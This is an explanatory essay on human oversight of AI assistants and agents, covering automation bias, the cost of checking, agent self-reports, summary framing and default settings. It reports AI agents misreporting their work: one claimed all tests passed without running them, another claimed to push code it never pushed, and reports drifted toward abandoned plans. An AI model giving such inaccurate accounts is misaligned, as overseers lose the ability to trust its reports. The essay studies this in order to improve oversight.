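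Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent, and the group given advice with errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference in choosing the correct leading diagnosis was 18.3 points. The second group received erroneous advice in only half of its cases, so if it did as well as the first group on the other half, the loss on the affected cases was about twice as large.

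This is good evidence that the quality of the advice affects what trained physicians conclude, even when they are free to ignore it. It is weaker evidence that bad advice misled them, because the trial compared bad AI advice with good AI advice, not with no advice. Some physicians may have failed on the altered cases only because they lacked the good advice that the other group received. Dratsch and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation. Skitka's experiment avoids it because half of the students had no aid, and it shows that people can miss things with an aid that they would have caught without one.

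Real systems also seldom get half of cases wrong. Errors that frequent might make physicians suspicious, so the trial could understate how often they would accept a rare one. Later research has tested remedies. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training in a trial of a behavioural nudge, a small prompt meant to make them examine the advice more closely when it is likely to be wrong.

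### Experience, training, accountability and workload

Experience helps in some settings, but not reliably. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with one. In a 1998 study, pilots with about 440 hours of flying noticed more automation failures than non-pilots, though both groups showed complacency. Other research found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Perhaps experience makes people better at judging the evidence but also gives them more years of seeing the automation work.

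The content of training affects how many errors people miss. In Skitka's second experiment, some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, some learned that they must, and some learned about automation bias, including both kinds of error and how to avoid them. Students told they could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, and those told they must followed 3.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those taught about automation bias followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect.

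None of this training reduced omission errors. One likely reason is that an unannounced event doesn't prompt people to recall their training the way a wrong instruction does. Training may therefore help the office user question a payment the assistant asks her to approve, but it probably won't help her find a client's message the assistant archived without telling her.

A policy may not be enough to make people feel accountable. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots formally accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may have made them careful, or careful people may simply tend to feel responsible. The same researchers later found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall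 performance or the accuracy of their decisions. What people are accountable for probably matters, because an employee who has to account for how many requests she clears has little reason to slow down.

The clearest practical lesson is that checkers need time free from other tasks, since people in the 1993 experiments monitored well when they had nothing else to do. An aid does not necessarily free up that time. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid found the session just as difficult as those without it and followed the moving target no better.

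### When light checking makes sense

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, argued that missing a failure does not prove that a person is complacent. Nobody can watch several instruments at once, so even someone who divides their attention optimally will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should ideally check each instrument, then show that they check less often than that.

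The same reasoning applies to the office assistant, which is right 98 per cent of the time. Suppose that checking a decision takes one minute and always finds any error, and that the user loses 30 minutes to each error she misses. She then loses an average of 0.02 × 30, or 0.6 minutes, on each unchecked decision, which is less than the minute a check takes. Over a day of 200 decisions, checking everything takes her 200 minutes and saves the 120 she would have lost to the four errors, so she is 80 minutes worse off.

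More generally, let *C* be the time a check takes, *p* the chance of an error, *q* the chance that the check catches it and *L* the loss if nobody does. Checking every decision pays only if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

For the office assistant, the average missed error would have to cost more than the 50 minutes of checking it takes to find one.

That average can hide a few very serious errors. Suppose that 49 errors in 50 still lose the user 30 minutes each, but the fiftieth loses her 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, because the assistant has paid a fraudulent invoice or lost an important client. In 2,500 decisions, about twelve and a half working days, there will be 50 errors on average, one of them serious. If she checks nothing, she loses 49 × 30 + 3,000, or 4,470 minutes. Checking all 2,500 decisions takes 2,500 minutes, so checking now saves her time, although the assistant is as accurate as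 before.

She can do even better if she knows where an expensive error could occur. Suppose it could occur only in a tenth of the decisions, such as payments and messages to clients, and errors are equally common everywhere. She would then check those 250 decisions and catch five errors, including the expensive one.

| What she checks | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to missed errors | Total |
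|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4,470 | 4,470 |
| Everything | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| The 250 risky decisions | 250 | 1,350 | 1,600 |

All of this assumes that her checks work. If she checks everything but catches only six in ten errors, whether small or large, her total rises to 4,288 minutes, barely less than if she checked nothing. A few careful checks can therefore be more useful than many hurried ones.

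She is also unlikely to learn the right checking policy from experience. Expensive errors come once in 2,500 decisions, so she has about a one in six chance of encountering none in a month of 22 working days. In such a month, every check will seem to confirm that checking wastes her time. A person can respond sensibly to everything she has seen and still check too little, because she has not yet encountered the errors that justify the effort.

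How well this defends the people in the experiments depends on what they gained by checking less. Skitka's students did better overall with the aid, so relying on it was reasonable. But watching the gauges less did not improve their tracking, which makes it harder to argue that they put that attention to better use. The defence is weaker still for the pilots, because mistakenly shutting down an engine can do far more harm than taking a moment to check the other instruments.

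The calculations also assume that the person who spends time checking is the one who bears the loss from an error. In an office or a hospital, the reviewer usually spends the time while a customer or patient bears most of the loss, so she may check less than they would want even if she correctly weighs her time against her own share of the loss. Her employer may also give her too little time. A clerk with four hours to approve 400 requests has 36 seconds for each, so if a proper check takes a minute, she cannot check them all, however conscientious she is.

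## What do summaries leave out, and how does that change decisions?

A clerk with 36 seconds for each request has no time to read everything an agent did, so she will probably rely on a summary. Whoever writes it chooses what to mention and how to frame it, including the wording, order and emphasis. Suppose the office assistant writes at the end of the day that it "booked the Lyon flight at the lowest fare". This is true, but its user doesn't learn that the plane leaves at 6.40, and "lowest fare" makes the booking sound like a success.

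Pilots monitor automation through instruments that somebody else designed, but an agent's user often reads the agent's own summary of its work. If the agent mistakes a client's note for advertising, it will presumably also consider the note too unimportant to mention, so the same misjudgment causes the bad decision and keeps it out of the summary.

### One action in eleven

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares what coding agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 sessions with real developers. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. The software that runs the agent logs these calls automatically, so the researchers could check the agent's account against a record it didn't write.

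For each session, they calculated omission, the share of logged actions that no claim in the self-report refers to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions mentioned in the report ÷ all logged actions).

If the log contains 44 actions and the agent mentions 4 of them, omission is 1 − 4/44, or about 0.91. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found an average omission of 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions they could score. In a typical session, the agent took 59 actions and made 4 claims about them.

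The researchers also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct. They gave each self-report to a language model, without the log, and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running commands. They scored the lists using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops when the model leaves out actions or lists ones that never happened. The lists matched the logs poorly, with an average score of 0.20. A short list scores badly on this measure even if everything on it is right. For example, four correct actions from a log of 44 would score 2 × 4/(4 + 44), or about 0.17. The researchers also told the model not to fill in what a competent agent would plausibly have done, whereas an experienced developer can guess much of that.

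The omission figure also needs caution, because the method matches each claim to at most one action. An agent that writes "read all the supplier's messages" gets credit for one action even if it opened thirty of them. With four claims and 44 actions, omission cannot fall below 0.91, however informative the claims are. The average therefore reflects the length of the reports as much as how well the agents chose what to include.

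A sparse report also isn't a reliable sign that something went wrong. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code. If the office user received an unusually brief summary one evening, she would have little reason to think the day had gone worse than usual.

### Reports that drift toward the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start. In the 2,646 sessions that had both a usable plan and a log, the agents abandoned an average of 28 per cent of their planned steps. This isn't necessarily bad, since an agent may open the files and find that its plan was wrong. Developers were no more likely to correct the work when the agent had strayed further from its plan.

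Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then compared the sequence of actions implied by each report with the plan and with the log. Across all sessions, the reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. When an agent followed its plan exactly, its report was typically closer to the log. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report shifted toward the plan (correlation 0.55). After the largest departures, the typical report resembled the abandoned plan more than what the agent had done.

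This comparison is coarse, because a typical report contains only four claims and the researchers sorted all actions into only six types. Both correlated scores also depend on the log, so part of the correlation could come from how they are calculated. But adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the result, which makes it harder to dismiss.

Suppose the office assistant planned to compare flights and trains for the Lyon trip, but the railway's website failed to load. It compares only flights, then writes that it "compared travel options and booked the cheapest". Its user would naturally assume that it had compared trains too.

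These results don't show how often agents make false claims. The researchers tried to measure this by having a language model judge whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not settle. When they checked 99 of these judgments by hand, the model and the human coder agreed on only 55. The model accepted 66 claims as supported, while the human accepted 36. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from this measure. The study also can't show how often agents lie, because lying requires an intention to deceive, which a log of tool calls cannot reveal.

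The hand check found some troubling examples. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another claimed to have sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, though the log contained no such command. About a third of all claims were about outcomes like these. Readers most need to check these claims, but often can't confirm them directly from the log. They can at least see whether the agent took a step that would have shown the outcome, such as running the tests.

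### Is leaving things out a fault?

Leaving an action out of a summary usually isn't a problem. Most of what an agent does is trivial, and a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log.

If the office assistant summarized its 200 decisions by mentioning only the four bad ones, the summary's omission score would be 0.98. If it instead listed the 196 good decisions and left out the four bad ones, the score would be 0.02. The second summary scores far better, but it is long and contains nothing that the user needs to change.

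The formula counts every action equally, so it can't show which omissions matter. Of the 355,942 actions in the coding sessions, 1,148 (about one in 310) looked like commands that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Agents could have left all of these out of their reports with hardly any effect on the average.

A better measure would give more weight to the actions a user would want to know about, but someone would have to set those weights. Software couldn't set them all by itself, because it can recognise an action such as a deletion, but only the user knows how much she dislikes, for example, a 6.40 departure.

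The formula also misses anything the agent failed to do, because a search that never happened leaves no entry in the log. Only about 5 per cent of the claims in the self-reports were about steps the agent had not taken. Yet the user might learn more from "did not look at trains" than from a list of the 60 flights the agent found.

### Showing more of the work

If a summary leaves out too much, a designer could show the user a trace, the record of the steps the agent took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that can operate a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

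In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

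Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and it was not always accurate. During a food order, one participant believed the trace's incorrect record that the agent had put three items in the basket, which contained two. A trace that includes the agent's own descriptions of its steps can therefore mislead in the same way as a self-report.

The second study tested shorter displays. Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was right. They recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants also took longest with the list.

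For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the list and linked each item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
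| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right. These results are tentative because there were so few participants. The margin of error for the time saved includes zero, and the margin for the increase in confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also use the browser to do a task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the two displays.

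The design of the list may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand but based it on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. Anyone who relied on the ticks was trusting the agent's claims, although the list looked more like an independent check.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the aquarium example, the reasonable process is to look up the ticket prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the price of the passes. An agent that invents one of the prices follows the same steps as one that finds them all, so an outline of the steps doesn't show the error.

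Suppose that 20 per cent of an agent's answers are wrong, and that its process looks reasonable for 95 per cent of the right answers and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. The chance that an answer with a reasonable-looking process is wrong is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95),

or about 19 per cent. The reviewer has learned almost nothing, but she may feel much safer. Self-reports that drift toward the plan could add to the problem, because a plan is usually tidier than the work that follows it.

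Seeing the agent's steps can still help people catch errors. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had skipped a required step, checking whether the writer of a review had a child. Others felt lost when a display separated the results from the steps that led to them. An outline can show that the agent skipped a step, but to spot a step done badly, the person checking the work needs to see the evidence, such as the page where the agent found the price.

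### Choices that nobody asked for

The aquarium had different prices for residents of Washington State. The agent assumed the family lived elsewhere, and only two participants noticed. For the Seattle Children's Museum, it assumed the family did live in the state. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that the museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's visitors had to tick a box to claim residency. The agent seems to have taken the easiest path each time, so its assumption about where the family lived depended on the layout of the web page, including the default state of a box.

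The instructions did not say where the family lived, so the agent didn't disobey anyone. But it made a choice that affected the answer, and most users never learned about it. Their involvement therefore didn't meet the first condition for being meaningful, that the person knows the system made a choice.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether other AI models, acting as monitors, can find choices like this. In one test, the researchers deleted 484 conditions from the instructions for 100 software projects and left the code unchanged. The monitors had to identify important behaviour in the code that the instructions no longer settled, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions that could reverse a ranking of models. In another test, the researchers changed 500 behaviours so that the code no longer followed its instructions but still passed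 its existing tests.

The most realistic test used 100 coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. The sessions came from the same public collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, and each monitoring model saw the record only up to the objection. With the original record, the best of eight models identified at least one key piece of evidence in 55 sessions. When Sun and colleagues first organised the record into related activities, the best result was 61 sessions. With the original record, the average success rate for three of the models fell from 67 per cent in the shortest third of sessions to 42 per cent in the longest third.

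These monitors had the whole record but had to guess what the user would care about. The user already knows that, but she usually sees only the summary. The test does not show how common silent choices are, because the researchers picked sessions in which somebody had objected.

Sun and colleagues also added their review method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. Codex disclosed the key issue in all five tasks with the review and in none without it. In one task, the checks on a connection to an outside service had passed only because the program reused a saved response and never contacted the service. Reporting that all checks passed would have been true but misleading. In another, the plan called for work on two measures of performance without prioritizing either, so Codex asked the user, who chose one. These five selected cases show that such a review can work, but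 we would need many more to know how often it does.

### How wording changes the message

Experiments on text summaries give better evidence about framing, because researchers can compare a summary with the original sentence by sentence. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compares 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. It looks for three changes that broaden a conclusion: turning a result about certain people into a claim about a whole group, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

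One trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary of the trial described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. A doctor who read only the summary would not know that the conclusion covered just two doses and 26 weeks of treatment.

ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models with experts who had summarised the same medical articles for a journal. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. The difference in likelihood was smaller. If the experts had drawn broad conclusions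 in half of their summaries, for example, the models would have done so in about 83 per cent of theirs.

This test is strict, since changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as broadening the conclusion. Many readers would not notice the difference or act on it, and the study did not test readers.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) studied changes of tone and tested readers. It found that language models changed the sentiment of the text in about 26 per cent of cases, for example from neutral to negative, and gave extra weight to the beginning of the text in about 10 per cent.

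A summary can differ in sentiment from the original review without distorting it. In one example, a customer praises a tablet's apps, complains about its storage and battery, and says that she is returning it. A language model classified the review as neutral but classified the summary, which kept the return and most of the complaints, as negative. A shopper might well think the summary conveyed the review's main point.

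The researchers had 70 people read either original reviews or summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases after reading a summary and 52 per cent after reading an original. The university describes this as customers being "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 62 per cent.

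However, the researchers chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, and these seem to be rare. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that four models turned a negative product review into a positive summary in only about 1 to 2 per cent of cases. For three of the four, shifts toward a more positive tone were about as common as shifts toward a more negative one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a drastic change of framing can affect what people say they would buy, but not that ordinary summaries make people buy more.

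The choice of what to mention can also skew a summary, even when every sentence in it is fair. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. The summaries pick out themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble one another more than real ones do.

Telling a model to be careful may not help. When Peters and Chin-Yee instructed models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled compared with a simple request for a summary. When Alessa and colleagues told one model to be unbiased and preserve the sentiment, the rate of sentiment changes rose from 14.5 to 15.2 per cent for product reviews and fell from 21.9 to 21.0 per cent for news interviews. These models are now old, and current ones may respond better, but users can't count on "be accurate" to fix a summary.

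### A better summary of the assistant's day

The office assistant might summarise its day like this:

> Handled 160 messages, 25 invoices and 15 travel decisions. Booked the Lyon flight at the lowest fare and kept the calendar free of clashes.

Nothing here is false, and the user could not find any of the four bad decisions from it. A more useful version would begin with the assistant's assumptions, the things it cannot undo and the work it has not finished:

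> I chose the 6.40 flight to Lyon over the 9.00 to save 30 euros, assuming that price mattered more than time. I did not look at trains. Free cancellation ends at 20.00 today. I declined Thursday's lunch, assuming that the meeting at the same time could not move. I also assumed that 41 messages were advertising and archived them, including two from people you have written to before, A. Moreau and J. Lind. I paid 24 invoices, which cannot be undone. I compared their totals with the orders but did not search the mail for later price changes. Another invoice does not match its order, and I have not paid it. I have not found a hotel in Lyon yet, and the usual one is full. Routine mail and travel decisions are in the full log.

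The user can read this in about half a minute. To write it, the assistant had to notice where it had chosen between options without an instruction, and compare the senders of archived messages with her past correspondence. It didn't need to know which of its decisions were bad. She can change the flight while changes are still free, write to the friend about lunch and recognise the former client's name. The delivery charge is harder to spot because she has to remember the supplier's promise or look for it, but she knows that the assistant didn't look for it.

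The new summary still leaves out nearly all of the 200 decisions. It identifies only six individually: the flight, the lunch, the two archived messages, the hotel and the unpaid invoice. Its omission score is therefore about 0.97, worse than the average for the coding agents.

However well it is worded, the list may also be incomplete, because the assistant can include only the assumptions it recognises. If it never considered trains, it won't mention that it didn't look for them. Ordinary software could fill in the payments and sent messages directly from the log, so that at least those lines don't depend on the assistant's judgment. The list's neatness is also a reason for caution, because people shown a similar display were confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

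On a busy day there might be forty assumptions instead of three, and she would start to skim them. The assistant could rank them, but a poor ranking would hide the important ones again. She could also shorten the list herself by answering recurring questions once. Once she tells the assistant that she will pay up to 50 euros more to leave after eight, it can book the nine o'clock flight without assuming anything about the price.

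## How much do defaults decide?

The office assistant has to assume how much the user would pay for a later flight until she tells it. That assumption is a default, which is what happens if a person does nothing. Defaults spare people many choices they don't want to make, but they also give whoever sets them some influence over what happens to everyone who never changes them.

Some things that people call defaults don't fit this definition. If a booking page preselects the 6.40 flight but the user still has to press "confirm", she gets no flight if she does nothing. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, give the example of a clinic that books patients in for a flu shot. Patients who do nothing have an appointment but don't get vaccinated. Research on defaults often covers preselected options as well as true no-action defaults.

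### Why people stay with a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) uses a framework by Dinner and colleagues (2011), which proposes that defaults work through ease, endorsement and endowment.

Ease means that people can keep the default without comparing the alternatives or filling in a form. Endorsement means that they read the default as advice from whoever set it. In one study, defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the designer. Endowment means that people treat the default as something they already have and judge other options against it. Losses tend to feel larger than equal gains, so any change can seem like a bad deal. If the assistant preselects the 6.40 flight, switching to the nine o'clock flight means losing 30 euros, whereas the opposite switch means losing more than two hours of sleep.

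The best way to reduce a default's influence depends on why people keep it. A bigger "change" button helps someone who keeps the default because switching takes effort, but it does little for someone who thinks the assistant has picked the best flight for her.

### Organ donors

The best-known evidence comes from Johnson and Goldstein (2003), who asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people started as non-donors and had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed to donate. When they started as donors and could opt out, 82 per cent stayed donors. When there was no default and they had to choose, 79 per cent agreed. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can't explain much of the difference. Compared with having no default, the donor default had hardly any effect, while the non-donor default lowered agreement by 37 percentage points.

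Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In the four countries where people had to opt in, between 4 and 28 per cent had consented to organ donation. In the opt-out countries, the rate ran from 86 to almost 100 per cent, but this counts everybody who had not objected, including people who had never thought about it. Actual donations differed far less. After adjusting for other differences between countries, they estimated that an opt-out default raised the number of donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people (about 16 per cent). A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), describes presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health services that procure organs.

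### The average effect and its spread

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, people were more likely to end up with an option if they had to opt out of it than if they had to opt in. The difference was 0.68 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In studies of yes-or-no choices, the difference was about 27 percentage points.

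These figures compare two opposite defaults. Preselecting an option on a page that previously had no default may have a much smaller effect. In the organ-donor experiment, consent rates under the two defaults differed by 40 points, but the rate under the donor default was only three points higher than with the neutral question.

The results also varied widely. In 46 of the 58 sets, the default had a significant effect in the expected direction. Ten showed no significant effect, and in the other two, people chose the option significantly less often when it was the default. Chance accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and seemed to have smaller ones on environmental choices, but most of the variation remained unexplained. The 27 points are therefore not a forecast for any particular screen.

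Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to involve ease, endorsement and endowment. Effects were larger where endorsement or endowment played a bigger part, but ease made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence that ease doesn't matter, because few of the experiments varied how hard it was to switch. Difficulty does vary in real systems. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which covers many techniques besides defaults, found that changes to effort had the largest average effect of six types, at 0.52 standard deviations.

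### How far publication bias reaches

Published studies can exaggerate an effect if researchers and journals don't publish disappointing results. This is a major criticism of research on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Defaults are one kind of nudge. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects of nudges and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data to correct for unpublished results and estimated an average of 0.04.

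Maier and colleagues did not analyse defaults separately, but as part of a broader category of nudges that change the structure of a decision. The estimated effect for that category fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of 0.00 to 0.43, and the data were about as likely with no average effect as with one. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely with an effect as without one. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) are also sceptical about nudges in general, but name defaults as an exception.

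Some nudges can also work well even when the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrected averages depend on assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically around the mean. Using only results in the expected direction, it estimated a corrected average of 0.37, with a wide interval of 0.14 to 0.60.

Government trials are a useful check because the teams that ran them kept a record of every result. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) analysed 126 trials by two American "nudge units", which covered more than 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. They attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. But they excluded changes of default, which only one of the government trials had tested,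 so the 1.4-point average does not measure the effect of defaults.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. They advise caution because such tests can mislead when results vary this much. The average of 0.68 is probably too high, given how much selective publication has inflated results in related research. But only a far larger correction would support the conclusion that defaults have no effect.

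### Preselected options

Few experiments have tested preselected options on people who use AI assistants, so the evidence on defaults comes mainly from other settings. The closest experiment is in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (Pilli and Nallur, 2025). A conversational agent gave 756 people a simple or a complex task, then a decision adapted from classic experiments on status-quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. After the simple task, the results agreed with the earlier research in two of three scenarios. The complex task shifted the effects in the expected direction, but the bias was significant in only one case.

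Advice also had a moderate effect in an experiment where people made their own choice first. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each then received either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI system and could revise their choice. Eighty-one per cent revised it, nearly all of them toward the recommendation and typically by about half of the suggested change. About 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final portfolios. Perhaps people hold on to a choice they have already made, and a preselected portfolio would have influenced them more. The experiment didn't test this, because everyone chose before seeing a recommendation.

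A preselected option probably matters most when people are in a hurry. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, including one with a nationally representative sample. Defaults had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer. If this carries over to office work, a preselected "approve" would sway a clerk who has 36 seconds per request more than it would sway a colleague who has five minutes.

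### Pre-filled drafts

A pre-filled draft is a preselected option hundreds of words long. Someone who accepts the draft accepts every claim in it, but may not think of each claim as a separate choice. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) notes that most commercial AI writing tools let users accept suggestions in a batch.

PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. They all worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many mistakes they would have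 made writing their own replies.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used AI drafts only 19.4 per cent of the time. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* explains that they could start from the draft, start from scratch or use their usual reply screen. Ignoring the draft therefore took little effort. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this explains the low use, but a designer who wants people to write their own replies could reasonably start by leaving the reply box empty.

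### The permission mode

An AI agent also comes with a permission mode, which might require it to ask before every action, only before payments, or never. This setting affects all 4,400 decisions that the office assistant makes in a month of 22 working days, whereas a preselected flight affects one trip. If the assistant ships in a mode that never asks, its user may not see any approval prompts unless she finds and changes the setting.

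Pensions are a better comparison than shopping because people set up a pension, like a permission mode, once and then seldom think about it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which employees were 50 per cent more likely to join a retirement plan if their employer enrolled them automatically. A default permission mode could have a similar effect. Changing it takes effort, and a new user may assume that the manufacturer has chosen the safest setting, when it may have chosen the one that makes the product feel fastest. After a few weeks, she is also used to the original mode, so more prompts would feel like a loss of convenience. Users can write their own permission rules, and some allow more automatic approval as they gain experience, but the shipped mode applies until they make a change.

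### When nobody answers

An agent that asks a question also needs a rule for what to do if no answer comes. Suppose the office assistant asks on Tuesday whether to pay an invoice for 640 euros, which is due on Friday. The total includes a delivery charge of 40 euros, and the assistant isn't sure whether the user owes it. She is travelling and doesn't see the question until Monday. The assistant could proceed, wait or cancel, with these costs:

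| What the assistant does on Friday | Cost if she owes the charge | Cost if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Proceeds: pays the full 640 euros | 0 | 40 euros |
| Waits: leaves the invoice unpaid and the question open | 15 euros (late fee) | 15 euros (late fee) |
| Cancels: returns the invoice to the supplier and closes the question | 60 euros (fees and lost time) | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that the charge is wrong, the average cost is 40 × *p* for proceeding, 15 for waiting and 60 × (1 − *p*) for cancelling. Proceeding is cheapest when *p* is below 37.5 per cent, waiting between 37.5 and 75 per cent, and cancelling above that.

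A rule that works well for routine payments can be a bad rule for the payments the assistant asks about. On the day described earlier, one invoice in 25 was wrong, which seems to favour paying, but if the assistant asks only about invoices that look odd, mistakes will be much more common among those. The possible loss matters too. If the whole invoice might be fraudulent, paying it could lose her 640 euros, and waiting becomes cheaper once the chance of fraud exceeds about 2.3 per cent.

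If the assistant waits, she can still make the decision on Monday, an advantage the table leaves out. If it has already paid, she has to ask for her money back. If it has cancelled the payment and closed the question, she may not realise that the supplier is still waiting for the money. But waiting isn't always safe, because once a deadline passes it can have the same effect as refusing. Here it may be best to pay the undisputed 600 euros and keep asking about the rest, if the supplier accepts part-payment.

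Whichever rule applies, the log should not record her silence as approval. She might have agreed, or she might have been travelling and missed the prompt. A company that counted unanswered prompts as consent could report approval rates as high as those of the opt-out countries, and an auditor would learn just as little from them about what people wanted.

### Defaults the user never sees

The experiments on people mostly concern defaults they could see and change. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, concludes that people's susceptibility to nudges depends on whether they already wanted the option, but not on whether the nudge is disclosed. Disclosure is still useful, because even a user who would strongly object to an assistant's assumption, such as that she wants the cheapest flight, can't correct it unless she knows about it.

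Hidden defaults can come from the websites an agent visits as well as from its own assumptions. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 AI agents, based on six models, to a simulated grocery shop, where they made 21,600 choices. The shop preselected one product in each category for some of the agents, which made them more likely to buy that product. More reasoning reduced the influence of the default, mainly in the larger models. But it also made agents, mainly those based on the smaller models, more responsive to social influence, such as a claim that other customers like a product.

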